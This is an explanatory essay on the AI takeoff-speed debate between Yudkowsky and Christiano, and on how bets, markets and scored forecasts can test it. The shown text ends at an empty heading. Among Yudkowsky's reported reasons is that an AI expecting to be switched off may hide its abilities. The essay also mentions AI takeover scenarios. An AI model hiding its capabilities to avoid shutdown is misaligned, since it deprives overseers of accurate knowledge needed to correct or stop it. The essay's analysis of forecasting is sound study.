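# Designing bets on the AI takeoff debate

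## The takeoff debate and how a bet works

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People have argued for years about how abrupt takeoff will be. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, the best-known early debate took place in 2008. The economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades and many inventors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later made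 new arguments for a gradual takeoff, and most of the present debate grew out of his exchange with Yudkowsky.

Practical choices depend on how fast takeoff is. If it is gradual, people will see it coming. They can test weaker systems, learn from the failures and involve governments, and the outcome will depend on ordinary politics and competition. If it is abrupt, there may be little warning, safety methods will have to work the first time, and whoever builds the first such system may decide the outcome alone. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff therefore has more reason to work on policy and institutions now, while someone who expects an abrupt one has more reason to work on the technical problem.

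### The four-year test and the reply to it

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the gradual view a definition that economic data could in principle settle. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling ahead of it, takeoff is fast. (Any one-year doubling sits inside some four-year stretch that also doubles, so the test only has content if the four-year interval finishes before the one-year interval starts.)

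Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The Bank of Canada (2026) projects that the world's potential output, meaning what economies can produce without overheating, will grow by 3.1% a year through 2029. At that pace, output would grow by 13% in four years and double in about 23. So even the "slow" scenario involves growth about six times as fast as today's.

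Christiano argued for a slow takeoff. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, and a slightly worse version of a hugely powerful AI would still be worth a great deal. With many people trying, someone should build the worse version first, sell it and change the economy with it. On this view, less powerful AI will already have transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrives. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

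Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and objected that it misdescribed its opponents. Christiano had pictured fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at something like 5% a year until an AI killed everyone more or less at once, so 3,000% growth would never appear in economic statistics. He was willing to call this "fast" under Christiano's test, provided the test counted an AI consuming the solar system as the first one-year doubling.

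Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting output to stay near trend. Regulators can hold up a useful product for years, so a self-driving car might be ready but still not on sale when the end comes. An AI that expects humans to switch it off may also hide what it can do, which would keep its abilities out of the growth figures. Other reasons concerned the technology itself. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001, and Yudkowsky thought AI systems that improve AI systems could cross a similar line. He also pointed out that humans have affected the planet far more than chimpanzees have, even though their brains are closely related.

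Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should pick up such gains along the way. He also expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but said the gap might be only a month.

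Both men expect AI that could transform or end human life. They disagree about what happens before superintelligence, particularly whether weaker AI will already have reshaped the economy and research by then.

### Why "slow" is a misleading word

In ordinary English a slow takeoff sounds like one that starts late or lasts a long time, and neither follows from Christiano's definition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts sets beside Christiano's, classified takeoffs by duration: slow takes decades or centuries, moderate takes months or years, and fast takes minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of how quick Christiano's slow takeoff could be. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output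 triples every year. The table shows the results, with human output growing 3% a year and set to 1 in the year when AI output matches it.

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | | 1% |
| −3 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 6% | 4% |
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 11% | 11% |
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 24% | 26% |
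| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 53% | 50% |
| +1 | 1.03 | 3.00 | 4.03 | just over 100% | 74% |

World output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, then doubles again in the following year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet AI grows from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years, and someone looking at the growth figures in year −3 would see only a good year.

This result depends on AI output tripling each year. If it grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as humans. World output would have grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years, making this a fast takeoff. In this model, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output growing a little more than threefold a year, so the two differ in degree.

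Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from trends in computing power, also regards "slow" as a misnomer. His curve has no jumps, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Christiano remarked that slower takeoff means faster progress, because on his view AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since in 2021 the people who expected a slow takeoff mostly expected big effects later in calendar time than he did. Christiano's claim holds if the end date is the same. If two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2040, the one who believes in slow takeoff expects AI to be remaking the economy by the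 mid-2030s, while the one who believes in fast takeoff expects ordinary growth until 2040. But takeoff speed doesn't determine the end date, so someone can expect a gradual takeoff that is over by 2030 or an abrupt one in 2070.

A bet on whether human-level AI will exist by some year tests beliefs about when it will arrive, often called timelines. It does little to test beliefs about takeoff speed, because people on either side of the takeoff debate can expect human-level AI early or late. "Gradual" and "abrupt" describe the two sides better than "slow" and "fast", which persist mainly because everyone already uses them.

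### Why the two sides turned to bets

By 2021 each side thought the known facts already favoured it. Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as jumps that had surprised gradualists. Christiano found AlphaGo unsurprising and thought GPT-3 was closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. In the comments that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Matthew Barnett noted that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern answered that the trend did not show at what point along it useful abilities would appear.

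Analogies did not settle the debate either, because nobody had a rule for choosing among them. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin, while Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution, chess engines and ships.

Christiano proposed that he and Yudkowsky both state their expectations in advance, with probabilities, so that they could later argue from those predictions rather than from hindsight. He offered to bet on nearly anything. They had trouble finding a question because their views predict much the same near future, or as Astral Codex Ten puts it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead." About three months after their chat, they agreed to bet on whether AI would do well enough at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date.

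Contributors to LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the takeoff debate, argue that if someone offers you a bet that is profitable by your own stated beliefs, you should take it. If you don't want to, perhaps you don't hold those beliefs as firmly as you said. People can have honest reasons to decline, such as doubt that the other person will pay, but the offer still makes them spell out what they expect to see.

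### Stakes, odds and break-even

In a simple bet, two people each put up a stake, and the winner takes both. The odds are the ratio between the stakes. Suppose Ana thinks some event will happen by the end of next year and Ben doubts it. Ana risks $3 to win Ben's $1.

Whether this is a good bet for Ana depends on how likely the event is. Call the probability *p*. She gains $1 with probability *p* and loses $3 with probability 1 − *p*, so her average profit is

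*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3 dollars.

That comes to zero when *p* is 0.75. She makes money on average if *p* is higher and loses money if it is lower. The break-even probability, 75%, is the bet's implied probability. For someone who risks *R* to win *W*, it is *R* / (*R* + *W*). It depends only on the ratio of *R* to *W*, so risking $300 to win $100 also has an implied probability of 75%.

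Ben takes the other side of the bet, risking $1 to win $3. He breaks even if the event has a 25% chance of not happening, which is the same 75% break-even point as Ana's. Suppose Ana believes the event is 90% likely and Ben believes it is 60% likely. Ana expects to make 4 × 0.9 − 3 = $0.60, and Ben expects to make 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, which is also $0.60. Both are willing to bet because their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

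Even when two people disagree, a particular bet may not appeal to both. If Ana puts the probability at 95% and Ben at 80%, both are above the 75% break-even point, so Ben would expect to lose money by taking the $1 side. They need odds with a break-even point between 80% and 95%. For example, Ana could risk $7 to win $1, which breaks even at 7/8, or 87.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to takeoff. Christiano's one-in-three chance of fast takeoff leaves about two in three for slow, so by his own numbers he should be indifferent to risking $2 to win $1 on the four-year test, and glad to bet on slow takeoff at even stakes. Someone who gave slow takeoff only a 20% chance would be just as glad to take the other side. On paper the gap between 20% and 67% leaves plenty of room for a deal. (Collecting the winnings after a fast takeoff is another matter.)

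### Private bets, prediction markets and scored forecasts

There are three common ways to put something at stake on a forecast.

In a private bet, like Ana and Ben's, two people choose the question, write the terms and fix the odds when they sign. This suits unusual or technical questions that interest few people, and it lets each side insist on wording that captures the point in dispute. However, each side has to find an opponent and trust them to pay. The Long Now Foundation runs a public version called Long Bets, where the stakes are philanthropic money and the foundation commits to seeing even very long wagers through to a result.

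A prediction market lets anyone bet on the question. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys at 75 cents risks that amount to win 25 cents, which is Ana's bet in a different form, with the same break-even probability of 75%. Unlike Ana, the buyer can sell before the answer is known, and the price moves as people trade. People who never trade can still read the price as a rough probability, which is a large part of the case for these markets.

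A scored forecast needs neither money nor an opponent. The forecaster states a probability, and a fixed rule turns it into a score once the answer is known. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. According to Astral Codex Ten, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus based on Christiano's four-year test stood at 69% for slow takeoff in 2022. A forecaster who gave that number would score 0.31² ≈ 0.10 if takeoff turned out slow and 0.69² ≈ 0.48 if it turned out fast, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. Because the gap is squared, a forecaster who believes 69% gets the best expected score by saying 69%.

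A scored forecast therefore gives an exact probability, while Ana's bet shows only that she thinks the event is more than 75% likely, assuming she is betting to make money. But a bad score harms only the forecaster's reputation, and only if someone goes back to check.

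## Breaking the takeoff question into claims that can be checked

A private bet, a prediction market and a scored forecast all need a question that somebody can answer on a known date. "Will takeoff be gradual?" doesn't qualify, because nobody can answer it until takeoff is nearly over. Bettors therefore look for sub-claims, which are narrower statements that one side's view implies, or at least makes more likely, and that people can check on their own. Most sub-claims start out vague, so someone has to operationalize them by giving them a measure, a threshold and a date. For example, "AI will earn a lot of money" could become "At least one company will report more than $500 billion of AI revenue for 2030."

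A bet designer can find sub-claims by writing each side's story as a chain of causes and noting what each side should expect to see at every stage. The designer then drops any observation that both sides expect about equally, or that will show up only at the very end. For takeoff, this leaves fewer sub-claims than one might hope.

### Two stories, stage by stage

The fullest versions of both stories come from the online chats that Yudkowsky and Christiano held in September 2021.

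In Christiano's story, AI gets a little more useful every year in every field where people work on it. Coding assistants start out bad, improve gradually, and eventually speed up programming a great deal. Investment grows as AI becomes more useful, until the effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories, data centres and research, costs something like $10 trillion. People use much of this AI to improve AI hardware and software. AI output doubles about once a year while humans drive the research. Once AI drives it, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. By then, hardware and software might account for 10–20% of world output.

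In Yudkowsky's story, companies build remarkable prototypes that the economy makes little use of. The law keeps some off the market, and others are not quite good enough, like a car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considered almost worthless. AI research still needs at least one more big idea, perhaps two to four. Someone finds it, possibly in a neglected part of the field, and the resulting system improves fast enough to outpace the human economy. He allowed for a strange period of three months to two years with "half-genius systems running around", but he thought they still wouldn't be allowed to build houses.

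Christiano and Yudkowsky expect nearly the same things over the first few years. Both would expect Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) to hold for another three years. A little later, AI should be earning serious money if Christiano is right, but it might also be doing so if Yudkowsky is right. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years on, AI was a pretty big deal but still fell well short of human generality.

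Some later events are no more useful. A strict Turing test, in which skilled judges try hard to tell an AI from a person, could not settle a bet in time. Yudkowsky expected no AI to pass it before the end of the world. Christiano expected none to pass it before world output had doubled in four years, and Yudkowsky expected no such doubling before the end either.

Factories that copy themselves were a more promising test. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could reproduce itself completely, including the mining and the chips, the world would clearly be Christiano's and not his. He regretted that an event like this could only prove Christiano right. But if seeing such a factory by 2035 should make people more confident in a gradual takeoff, reaching 2035 without one should make them less confident. Suppose gradualists gave the factory a 40% chance by that date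 and their opponents gave it 5%. Its absence, which the gradualists had rated 60% likely and their opponents 95% likely, would then be mild evidence for the opponents. This works only if the gradualists name a date, and Christiano described an order of events without dates.

### The four cruxes

A crux is a point that would change a person's overall view if they turned out to be wrong about it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post from a project that models arguments about AI risk in software, splits the takeoff question into four cruxes. All four concern the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that humans do.

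- Intelligence explosion: will AI that improves AI push the rate of progress towards vertical over a large range of ability?
- Discontinuity: will ability jump far above its earlier trend around the time such machines arrive, even without self-improvement?
- Economic speed: how fast will the world economy grow once the technology has matured?
- Distribution: will many comparably powerful systems exist, or only one or a few?

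The post gives its understanding of how three well-known participants, and a sceptic, would answer.

| Crux | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic speed | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
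| Distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, so a bet on whether AI will eventually improve itself explosively would put them on the same side, against Hanson. They disagree about whether AI ability will jump beforehand, and most of their other disagreements follow from that one. If ability jumps, one project presumably gets there first, which concentrates power in that project at least for a while. An explosion alone doesn't concentrate power this way, since progress could accelerate everywhere at once.

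A jump could happen in several ways. The last component may be like a missing gear, without which the rest of the machine does very little. The post's example is a computer emulation of a human brain, where 99% of the work presumably yields far less than 99% of the ability. Or only a few breakthroughs may remain, so each one is a large step. The post counts up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs as "few", and three to nine paradigms with 10 to 100 breakthroughs as "intermediate". These counts are hard to bet on because the post says it has no settled definition of a breakthrough. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into the same problem when Christiano listed possible changes to the design of language models and Yudkowsky labelled each one large or small. Christiano pointed out that, by those labels, large changes were already arriving more than once a year.

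The post also treats an AI's intelligence and its usefulness as a single quantity, which it says is a simplification. Suppose more computing power raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, in line with the trend. If the better model can plan a year ahead and the weaker one only a day ahead, its economic value might still jump. Two people could then disagree about whether a jump had happened, because one looked at the test score and the other at economic value.

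People who doubt that takeoff will happen at all need a different question. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the 2021 chats, proposes one in Planned Obsolescence. If AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, will physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots then make in each calendar year? On the abrupt view, little changes for some months while AI improves its own software, and then these technologies make centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On the gradual view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the world becomes unrecognizable over several years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or think that AI will be needed just to keep up the old pace.

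Cotra's yardstick has a natural unit and produces very different numbers for the three groups, but bettors couldn't use it until AI had automated science. However, she adds that on the gradual view, physical technology should show signs of speeding up before then, and people could look for those signs early.

### Six candidates

The table lists the sub-claims that come up most often in the debate, with what each side should expect.

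| Sub-claim | Measure | If takeoff is gradual | If takeoff is abrupt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speedup | Pace of AI progress with AI help, divided by the pace without it | Passes 2 well before the decisive jump, then keeps doubling | Can stay close to 1 until shortly before the jump | Nobody observes the pace without AI |
| Breaks in benchmark trends | How many tests on a fixed list show scores far above the trend line | Few, and fewer as the field gets crowded | More, though nobody knows on which tests | People disagree about where the line was |
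| Investment | Spending on the largest model, or on all AI development | Reaches trillions of dollars before the jump | Can stay in the tens of billions | An abrupt takeoff can happen at any level of spending |
| Revenue | Yearly sales of AI products | Grows smoothly from a small start | Stays flat for years, or leaps | Sales also depend on competition and regulation |
| Economic growth | Yearly growth of world output | Rises far above trend first | Stays near trend until the end | The answer comes late |
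| Lead of the first developer | Time or computing power the nearest rival needs to match the best system | Rivals stay close | One project can get far ahead | Companies keep their best systems private |

A claim that a benchmark will break from its trend should give the size of the break as well as its direction. In the 2021 chats, Christiano estimated the size of one such break, in the board game Go. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By DeepMind's figures, its strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012. That much progress would have taken 16 years at the old pace but took about five, which put the program 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano thought part of this lead came from better hardware and a rating method that exaggerates, and settled on roughly ten years.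 Earlier in the same conversation he had said five or six. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a scale, after the fact, on which a surprise looked predictable. Bettors can avoid this argument by choosing the scale and drawing the trend line before the results are in.

The level of AI investment and the speed at which it rises can favour opposite sides. Yudkowsky said that a single project costing more than $50 billion would slightly favour Christiano's view, and that at $10 trillion the evidence might favour it by about 20 to 1. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the industry went from having spent $100 billion in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Davidson's model includes a "wakeup time", when investors realize that AI matters and funding rises sharply, which he guessed would come around 2034. Astral Codex Ten later called that date far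 too conservative. But an early wakeup mostly shows that AI is arriving sooner, which either side could have expected.

**Revenue.** Christiano forecast that sales of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, and he offered to bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast. Christiano wanted to bet on one side of a number instead, because big jumps in value would surprise him, while a product that failed to sell would surprise him no more than it would Yudkowsky. They also considered betting on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps, but never said how jumpy it would have to be. Each saw a way the bet could be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might adopt a much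 better tool slowly, which would hide a jump in ability, and competition could keep a company's earnings well below the value of its product.

Official statistics already measure economic growth, but world output is a mixture of many things, so an enormous difference in what AI can do can have little effect on the total. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper without changing the price of the other half. The basket now costs $55. If AI instead makes the same half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50.

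**The lead.** *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists factors that affect whether laggards catch up. Catching up is easier if copying a successful project is easier than making the original discovery. It is harder if developers keep their innovations secret and gain more by using them than by selling them, which becomes more likely as progress speeds up. Bets on the lead would have to account for this secrecy, because two companies selling similar products may have very different unreleased systems.

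### What it means for AI to make research twice as fast

AI research speedup is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than it would without. At a speedup of 2, the field makes as much progress in one year as it would in two years without AI help. Of the six candidates, this one is closest to the central disagreement. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to take over AI research eventually, but they disagree about whether a long period of partial speedup comes first.

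They also had trouble agreeing on what the phrase meant. Christiano predicted that at some point an AI system would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether a simple algorithm would qualify if it helped lay out a better chip, and the chip let people write a research paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it wouldn't, because the whole field had to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors, and Christiano replied that he meant total output, including the effect of any real bottlenecks.

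Yudkowsky objected that if human gatekeepers became the main bottleneck, the speedup might never reach 2, and Christiano's story would seem to rule out any takeoff. Christiano accepted that his forecast would be wrong in that case. He thought an abrupt takeoff very likely if people first refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. So a low speedup can mean either that AI isn't capable enough yet or that nobody is letting it help, and the two have very different implications for what comes next.

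Bottlenecks also explain why we can infer little about a project's overall speedup from impressive results on one task. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that nobody could say what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. He felt that the field had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020 but couldn't say what had moved faster. Christiano suggested two measures. One was the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. For one standard image-recognition test, it had been halving roughly every year. The other was the quality of the output, or the revenue, that a fixed amount of resources produces. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be cool to measure but doubted that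 it mattered for anything important.

Even with an agreed measure, bettors would have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Suppose the computing power needed for a fixed task used to halve every twelve months and now halves every six. Progress by this measure is twice as fast. But if AI companies tripled their research staff over the same period, some of the gain comes from the extra people. To isolate AI's contribution, bettors would need to know how fast the same companies, with the same staff and chips, would have progressed without AI. They can only estimate this, for example by running experiments on individual tasks or asking researchers, and they would have to agree in advance whose estimate counts.

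### The search for a bet in 2021

Christiano was fed up with hearing that people with his views were always surprised by reality. If that was true, he said, Yudkowsky should be able to win money from him. He offered to bet on almost any quantity or yes/no question Yudkowsky named. His own suggestions included the economic value of language models in two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, progress in robotics, the size of various industries, wages, and the price of computing power.

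Yudkowsky complained that he and Christiano would both look up the same trends. On any particular question, Christiano would extrapolate the graph, but so would a superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), and Yudkowsky usually had no better method himself. He did make one general prediction, that AI would keep taking less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. But he expected that someone would collect the data, Christiano would say that he too expected the trend to continue, and they would have nothing left to bet on. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about how often a trend that nobody had picked out in advance would break upward.

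Cotra tried to turn that into a bet. She first asked about MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems, and whether Yudkowsky would prefer six benchmarks to one. She later proposed a general version, which would find the trend linking each of *N* performance metrics to model size and bet that more than *K* of the metrics would break upward from their trends within two or three years.

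With a basket of trends, nobody needs to know which one will break. The gap between the two sides' odds depends on how often each expects breaks. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the talks, reports some estimates from the history of technology. A team led by Katja Grace found ten large jumps, each worth at least a century of earlier progress, in 38 trends. The team had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so this doesn't give an overall rate. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated the rate at 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, maybe as low as 5%.

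Neither estimate was about benchmarks, but they can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose one person gives each metric a 5% chance of breaking upward during the bet and another gives it 24%. With a basket of ten metrics and *K* = 1, the bet pays if at least two break. If the metrics are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 9% for the first person and, by the same calculation, about 73% for the second. A difference that was hard to bet on for one metric becomes much larger for the basket. But AI benchmarks aren't independent, because one better training method can lift them all. If all ten always moved together, the probabilities would fall back to 5% and 24%.

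Yudkowsky agreed with the idea in principle but was pessimistic about settling the terms. He worried about Christiano's definition of "break" and about the probabilities, which both of them would again take from past data. He believed that benchmark trends in particular tend to continue, partly because developers work to raise the scores. He thought people's sense of how intelligent an AI seems would be harder to game, but also much harder to bet on.

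Another idea was to bet only where one side disagreed with good forecasters. Christiano said he expected to beat superforecasters on most questions about machine learning. Yudkowsky liked this because it would show where Christiano's way of thinking led to something unusual. Cotra proposed finding forecasts that Yudkowsky would defer to and Christiano would dispute, but Christiano didn't know whether superforecasters had made any public forecasts on these topics. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the chat, pointed to an AI tournament on Metaculus, but the group didn't go through its questions. Yudkowsky also wouldn't promise to side with the superforecasters, because they had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of winning its match against the champion Lee Sedol, which it won.

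Yudkowsky and Christiano each tried to describe events that would make him feel he was living in the other's world. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea in a crowded field improved results more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano checked the original 2017 paper and found that it had cut computing power roughly 100-fold on English–German translation and 10-fold on English–French. He hadn't expected that, and said it counted against his view. He added that if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another Google laboratory, by a factor of ten in computing power on translation the following year, that would be "a significant strike" against him. Yudkowsky thought they were making progress. They still had to decide which fields were crowded enough to count, and find developers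 willing to publish how much computing power they had used.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to exchanging odds over the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. Yudkowsky suggested that if a machine proved it before AI had greatly raised world economic growth, that would fit his view better. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof coming before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three, and guessed that Yudkowsky might be above 90%. Yudkowsky wouldn't go that high, because although he was confident that the growth wouldn't happen, he was less sure that anyone would get round to the proof. He gave the proof a 65% chance of coming before the end of the world if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it was about five years away. Christiano then said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to come late,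 leaving plenty of time for a proof first. AI did prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, while world growth was nowhere near 7%. Yudkowsky would have won the bet, but Christiano had already explained why he would learn little about takeoff from a proof.

The two men also discussed a less formal alternative to a bet. Each would describe what he expected over the next three years, and someone would review the predictions afterwards. Any prediction that the other had marked with a thumbs-up would count for neither side. This is an easy way to exclude shared expectations, and it doesn't require odds. They did eventually agree on one bet, about the Mathematical Olympiad.

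### Why so little came of it

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had been unwilling to bet. He thought Yudkowsky's view either made no near-term predictions beyond the obvious ones or made predictions too abstract to bet on. He gave no credit for the hours spent looking for a bet, since a person can appear to try without ever risking being wrong. He wanted probabilities and the conditions for settling them.

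A defender of Yudkowsky replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. People could use physics to predict that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon long before anyone could predict what rockets would be able to do in five years. On this view, Christiano was the one claiming to know the path, so he should have listed detailed predictions of smooth progress, and Yudkowsky would have bet against the list as a whole.

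The reply is right that a view can be correct about the end and have little to add about the next three years. But Christiano had offered to make a forecast on any topic Yudkowsky picked and let him bet against it. Someone who thinks a forecaster is overconfident can accept such an offer without knowing which way things will go. For example, if Christiano were 90% sure that next year's score on some test would fall within a certain range, and Yudkowsky thought the chance was only 70%, they could bet on it at odds that break even at 80%. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think he knew numbers, and that learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields wasn't the right use of his effort.

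He therefore can't count AlphaGo and GPT-3 as successes for his view of takeoff, though this doesn't make the view wrong. If the view didn't help him forecast AI's next steps better than anyone else, it didn't predict those systems either. Christiano made the same point at the time. I think that point and the list of events that would have embarrassed him are the most useful results of the search.

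### A test for a usable sub-claim

The failures of 2021 suggest four checks to make before betting on a sub-claim.

- The two sides give it different odds. Three more years of Moore's law fails this check, and so does any benchmark on which both would extrapolate the same line.
- It resolves early, while there is still time to act on the answer. World growth of 10% a year would separate the two views well, but might come only shortly before the end.
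- Anyone can measure it, including people who disagree about takeoff. "Research is twice as fast" fails until someone fixes a unit of progress and a way to estimate what would have happened without AI.
- It bears on a crux, so that the loser has a reason to change their mind about takeoff. The Riemann hypothesis did badly here, at least for Christiano.

None of the six candidates passes all four checks as it stands. Economic growth is easy to measure and close to a crux, but would show a takeoff late. Research speedup is close to a crux and should show up early, but is the hardest to measure. Investment and revenue provide early evidence and are fairly easy to measure, but almost any figures are compatible with an abrupt takeoff. The first developer's lead bears on a crux, but outsiders see only the part that companies reveal. A basket of benchmarks can pass the first three checks if the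 bettors agree on what counts as a break, but high scores may not mean that AI has become more useful.

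## How much a bet can tell: the Math Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Both men stated their probabilities in public, and the result came in July 2025, so anyone can work out that it should not have changed their mind very much.

IMO contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Every problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold.

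### The terms

The bet grew out of a discussion in November 2021, when someone mentioned that Metaculus forecasters saw about an 8% chance that by 2025 an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, then went through ten recent contests, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. He had underestimated how often four of the six problems are enough for gold. He thought gold was probably out of the program's reach in four of the contests, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. He raised his estimate to 8%.

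Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, a claim for which Yudkowsky gave no number. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, Christiano named problem 6, with problem 3 as a substitute in certain cases, such as when problem 6 was about geometry.

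Christiano and Yudkowsky bet what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how much weight other people should give to their views, rather than money. Christiano suspected Yudkowsky would want a lot of credit for a win. If so, he thought Yudkowsky should state a higher probability in advance, so that he would also lose more credit if no AI won gold. Christiano emailed him about it and afterwards treated the prediction as a flat 16%.

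### Likelihood ratios and bits

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome under one view divided by its probability under the other. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, it would be 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095 in Christiano's favour.

Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update a belief:

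odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

An observer who initially trusts the two men equally should favour Yudkowsky by 2:1 after a gold, or 67%. After four contests without a gold, the observer should favour Christiano by 1.095:1, or about 52%. Someone who began 90% confident in Christiano's view would still be 82% confident after a gold, since the odds would only fall from 9:1 to 9:2.

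When several independent bets settle, their likelihood ratios multiply. People often take the base-2 logarithm of each ratio so that they can add instead, and they call the unit a bit. A gold was log₂ 2 = 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had rated it twice as likely as Christiano did. No gold was log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano's view, which he rounded to an eighth. Christiano would have had to win seven or eight bets like this one to make up for losing one.

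As Christiano pointed out in the comments, a money bet gives the same numbers if both people use the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that maximizes a bankroll's long-run growth. If each man starts with $1,000, their stakes match at odds that break even when the chance of a gold is 12%, halfway between their estimates. Yudkowsky risks about $45 to win $333. If there is a gold, he ends up with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If there isn't, Christiano has $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955, a ratio of 1.095 to 1.

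### What Christiano said he would change

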